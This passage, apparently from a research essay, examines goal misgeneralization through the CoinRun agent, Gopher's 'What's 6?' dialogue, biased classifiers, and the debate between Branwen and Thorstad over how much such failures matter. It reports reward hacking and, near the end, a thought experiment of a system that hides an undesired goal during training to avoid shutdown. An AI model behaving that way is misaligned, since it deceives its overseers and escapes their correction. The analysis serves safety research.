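The prior weights represent how plausible each reward or rule seemed before anyone observed the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues define a policy as showing goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and its trajectories there are, on average, more probable under the agent description than under the device description. The same calculation can estimate which reward the policy seems to pursue.

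The test of the definition used a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Each possible reward favoured one square that the agent could reach. Each possible device chose a move according to whether an empty square, a wall, the start or the goal was directly ahead. Both descriptions allowed some random moves. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

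| Behaviour | Agent description | Device description | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The second row represents goal misgeneralization. The difference between 30 and 14.1 is 15.9, and e^15.9 is about 8 million, so the agent description makes this behaviour about 8 million times as probable as the device description does. The last row represents a capability failure, and the device description makes that behaviour about 14 times as probable as the agent description does. The calculation alone does not distinguish the second row from the third, because both systems head for a particular square. Only the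 low reward shows that the system in the second row is heading for the wrong square.

This check is limited because a script, not a trained network, generated the trajectories. The list of possible rewards also included one for reaching the old position, which exactly described the misgeneralizing behaviour.

A real task has no such list. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing sensible prior weights for possible goals is hard and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. The result also depends on which devices are considered. If they included the simple fixed rule "always move right", the calculation might classify an agent running through an empty level as a device. The CoinRun agent also avoided monsters and obstacles, which such a rule would not explain. That is a good informal reason to call its behaviour goal-directed, but nobody has shown it with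 this calculation.

### A definition that includes classifiers

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any system that learns. It occurs when the system could achieve the intended goal in a new setting, but its behaviour there fits a different goal. They count a system as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well, perhaps with a better prompt or a little extra training, would be quick compared with training a system from scratch. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

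Their language model example involves no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about expressions such as x + y − 3. In each one, the computer asked the user for the values of exactly two unknown variables and then gave the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user replied.

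Gopher could do the sum, but its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering. The sample dialogues were as consistent with that goal as with the intended one. The prompt also included an instruction to give the result when all the values were known, but Gopher followed the pattern in the examples instead.

The CoinRun agent probably meets this definition too. Armstrong and colleagues' agent reached the coin more often after only 100,000 further time steps of training, whereas Langosco and colleagues trained theirs for 200 million. This suggests that the agent already had most of the skills it needed.

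Shah and colleagues also list several image classifiers as examples, but their definition does not fit all of them equally well. The pneumonia network could distinguish sick from healthy patients within one hospital, so it had some of the required ability. Wu and Zhang's classifier would qualify only if quick tuning could make it recognise criminals, which is impossible if faces do not reveal criminality. Shah and colleagues say its learned goal was detecting smiles, but this is a critic's untested suggestion. The wolf classifier is also a doubtful example because it used features from an early layer that carried little information about a wolf's shape.

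### Why goals and capabilities are hard to separate in a classifier

Langosco and colleagues write that in reinforcement learning, an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of how the environment works, and its goal to the reward function. The CoinRun agent's jumps demonstrated its capabilities even as it ran past the coin.

A classifier gives only one answer for each picture. If it calls a gull in a forest a landbird, the answer does not show whether it failed to detect the gull or detected it but gave more weight to the trees. The first would be a capability failure, and the second would resemble goal misgeneralization. Kirichenko and colleagues had to retrain the last layer of the Waterbirds network to find out that the network had mostly detected the bird.

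The score can also help distinguish a network that has lost its skill from one that follows another rule. The first should do about as well as guessing, but the second will do worse than guessing whenever its rule conflicts with the label. BERT got every sentence pair wrong when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, a result that random errors would not produce.

Shah and colleagues observed the same pattern in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the experimenters substituted a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent kept following and did far worse than an agent moving at random. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck, a capability failure that reduced its performance much less.

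These comparisons suggest that agents and classifiers fail for the same reason, but that the failure can do more harm in an agent. A wrong label has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent's action changes the situation it faces next. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of agents built from language models, points out that a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. The danger still depends on what people use the system for. A hospital that relied on a faulty pneumonia classifier could harm more people than an agent in a video game.

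### The dispute over importance

According to *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, Yudkowsky used the tank story to illustrate the danger of teaching goals to advanced AI systems through examples. If a network can learn to detect cloudy weather instead of tanks, a network trained on examples of good outcomes might learn to value something that merely accompanied them.

Yudkowsky had criticised Bill Hibbard's 2001 article on superintelligent machines. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard objected to the comparison and said that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular kind of neural network. He described reinforcement learning as only a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them.

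CoinRun shows why separating motive from means offers less protection than Hibbard implied. The reward for the coin shaped the network during training, but the finished agent did not use the reward function to choose its actions. It acted on what the network had learned, in which motive and means were no longer separate. The tank story is poor evidence for Yudkowsky's warning because it probably never happened, but the coin agent is a documented example of what he described.

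Branwen accepts that biased data cause real failures but thinks that the tank story exaggerates their importance. He argues that the problem tends to limit itself, especially in a system that keeps learning, because each visible error can become a training example that contradicts the shortcut. He also cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros of older image classifiers. A car classifier trained on one image collection scored 57% on that collection and 36% on another, which is a large drop but not a complete failure.

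He worries more about a wrong reward function. Better data cannot correct it, and a better learning algorithm will optimize it more effectively. One of his examples is a program that was rewarded for hitting targets in a boat race, so it circled among them and never finished. On Helff and colleagues' train puzzles, GPT-5 mini gave useless lists of names more often at higher reasoning effort, which supports his point.

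The argument about self-correction holds only if someone notices the error, finds out the right answer and retrains the system. CoinRun meets all three conditions, because the game records every missed coin. In a hospital, nobody may learn that a network missed a patient's pneumonia unless doctors follow up the patients it cleared. Using the criminality classifier could even strengthen its error. If the police investigated mainly the men it flagged, they would find more crimes among those men, and the new labels would seem to confirm its predictions.

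The correction may also come too late. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent received a reward for each tree it chopped down and kept learning as it went. Trees grew back faster when more were standing, so the best long-term policy was to leave some. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. This supports Branwen's claim that further training can correct the error. But when the experimenters changed the game so that an empty forest could not regrow, the agent never recovered.

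Langosco and colleagues do not discuss Branwen, but their results bear on his ranking of the two problems, because their agent learned a different goal even though its reward function was correct. Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives: the one the designers want, the one the reward function specifies, and the one the system's behaviour implies. Branwen is concerned mainly with the difference between the first and second, and Langosco and colleagues with the difference between the second and third; a developer who eliminates one difference may still have the other.

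Biased data can lead to a wrong reward function, as when a reward model has learned to favour long answers. A more capable language model will exploit that error more effectively. Branwen's reasons for worrying about wrong rewards therefore also apply to biased data whenever a system learns its rewards from examples.

### Arguments about advanced systems

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both problems as ways for a system to acquire goals that its developers did not intend. Its example of a wrong reward is an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Its example of goal misgeneralization is the coin agent, which it says went to the coin's original location. In the wall test, however, the agent ran past that spot every time it reached the wall.

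Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that such examples support predictions of catastrophe. He is responding to the argument that power would be useful to AI systems with many different goals, so they might seize it from humanity. He points out that a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would have an unintended goal, but this would not make it dangerous. The argument depends on a much larger error, and he thinks no known case of goal misgeneralization involves one nearly large enough.

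He adds that many of the known cases involve very simple systems. He expects such errors to become fewer and smaller as systems become more capable and train on more varied data. A language model trained on text about nearly every subject can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. He put this strategy to GPT-4o, which rejected it as inefficient.

The evidence from language models partly supports him, because broader training seems to have removed some simple shortcuts. GPT-4 did much better than BERT on sentence pairs with misleading shared words, and the newer models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested did not need the usual cues.

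GPT-4o's answer about the keys is weaker evidence. It shows that the model can recognise a bad strategy when someone describes it, but not what the model would do after thousands of training games in which collecting keys had always helped. Gopher had an explicit instruction and still produced "What's 6?". This mistake shows that a model can receive the right instruction and follow a different pattern, but Gopher was a much earlier model, so current models may not behave the same way.

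Shah and colleagues give a more general reason to doubt that more varied training data would solve the problem, which is that some conditions never change in the data, however varied they are. Their example is an imagined AI assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. It might have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings wherever she preferred. During the pandemic it might continue to book them, and even try to persuade her to go, despite having information that she wanted a video call. More data would help only if the developers thought to include a pandemic or something similar.

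They also describe a system that pursues an undesired goal but knows that its developers may shut it down if it behaves badly. During training, it would act exactly like a system with the intended goal, so no score based on behaviour could distinguish them. This thought experiment does not show that training would produce such a system, but it does weaken Thorstad's inference, because a system might be able to explain what people want without pursuing it.

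Neither side has good evidence about how likely catastrophic failures are. The known cases caused modest harm, but they come mostly from small systems in artificial settings, so they cannot show whether large systems will fail catastrophically. Shah and colleagues propose measuring how often a system pursues the wrong goal when a previously constant condition changes, and whether this happens more or less often as systems grow.

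Developers might also try to catch the problem while an agent is working. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* discusses process reward models, which score each intermediate step instead of only the final answer. Most of the evidence for them comes from mathematics, where a person or program can check many steps separately. That evidence does not show that these models would detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective through a long series of individually sound steps.
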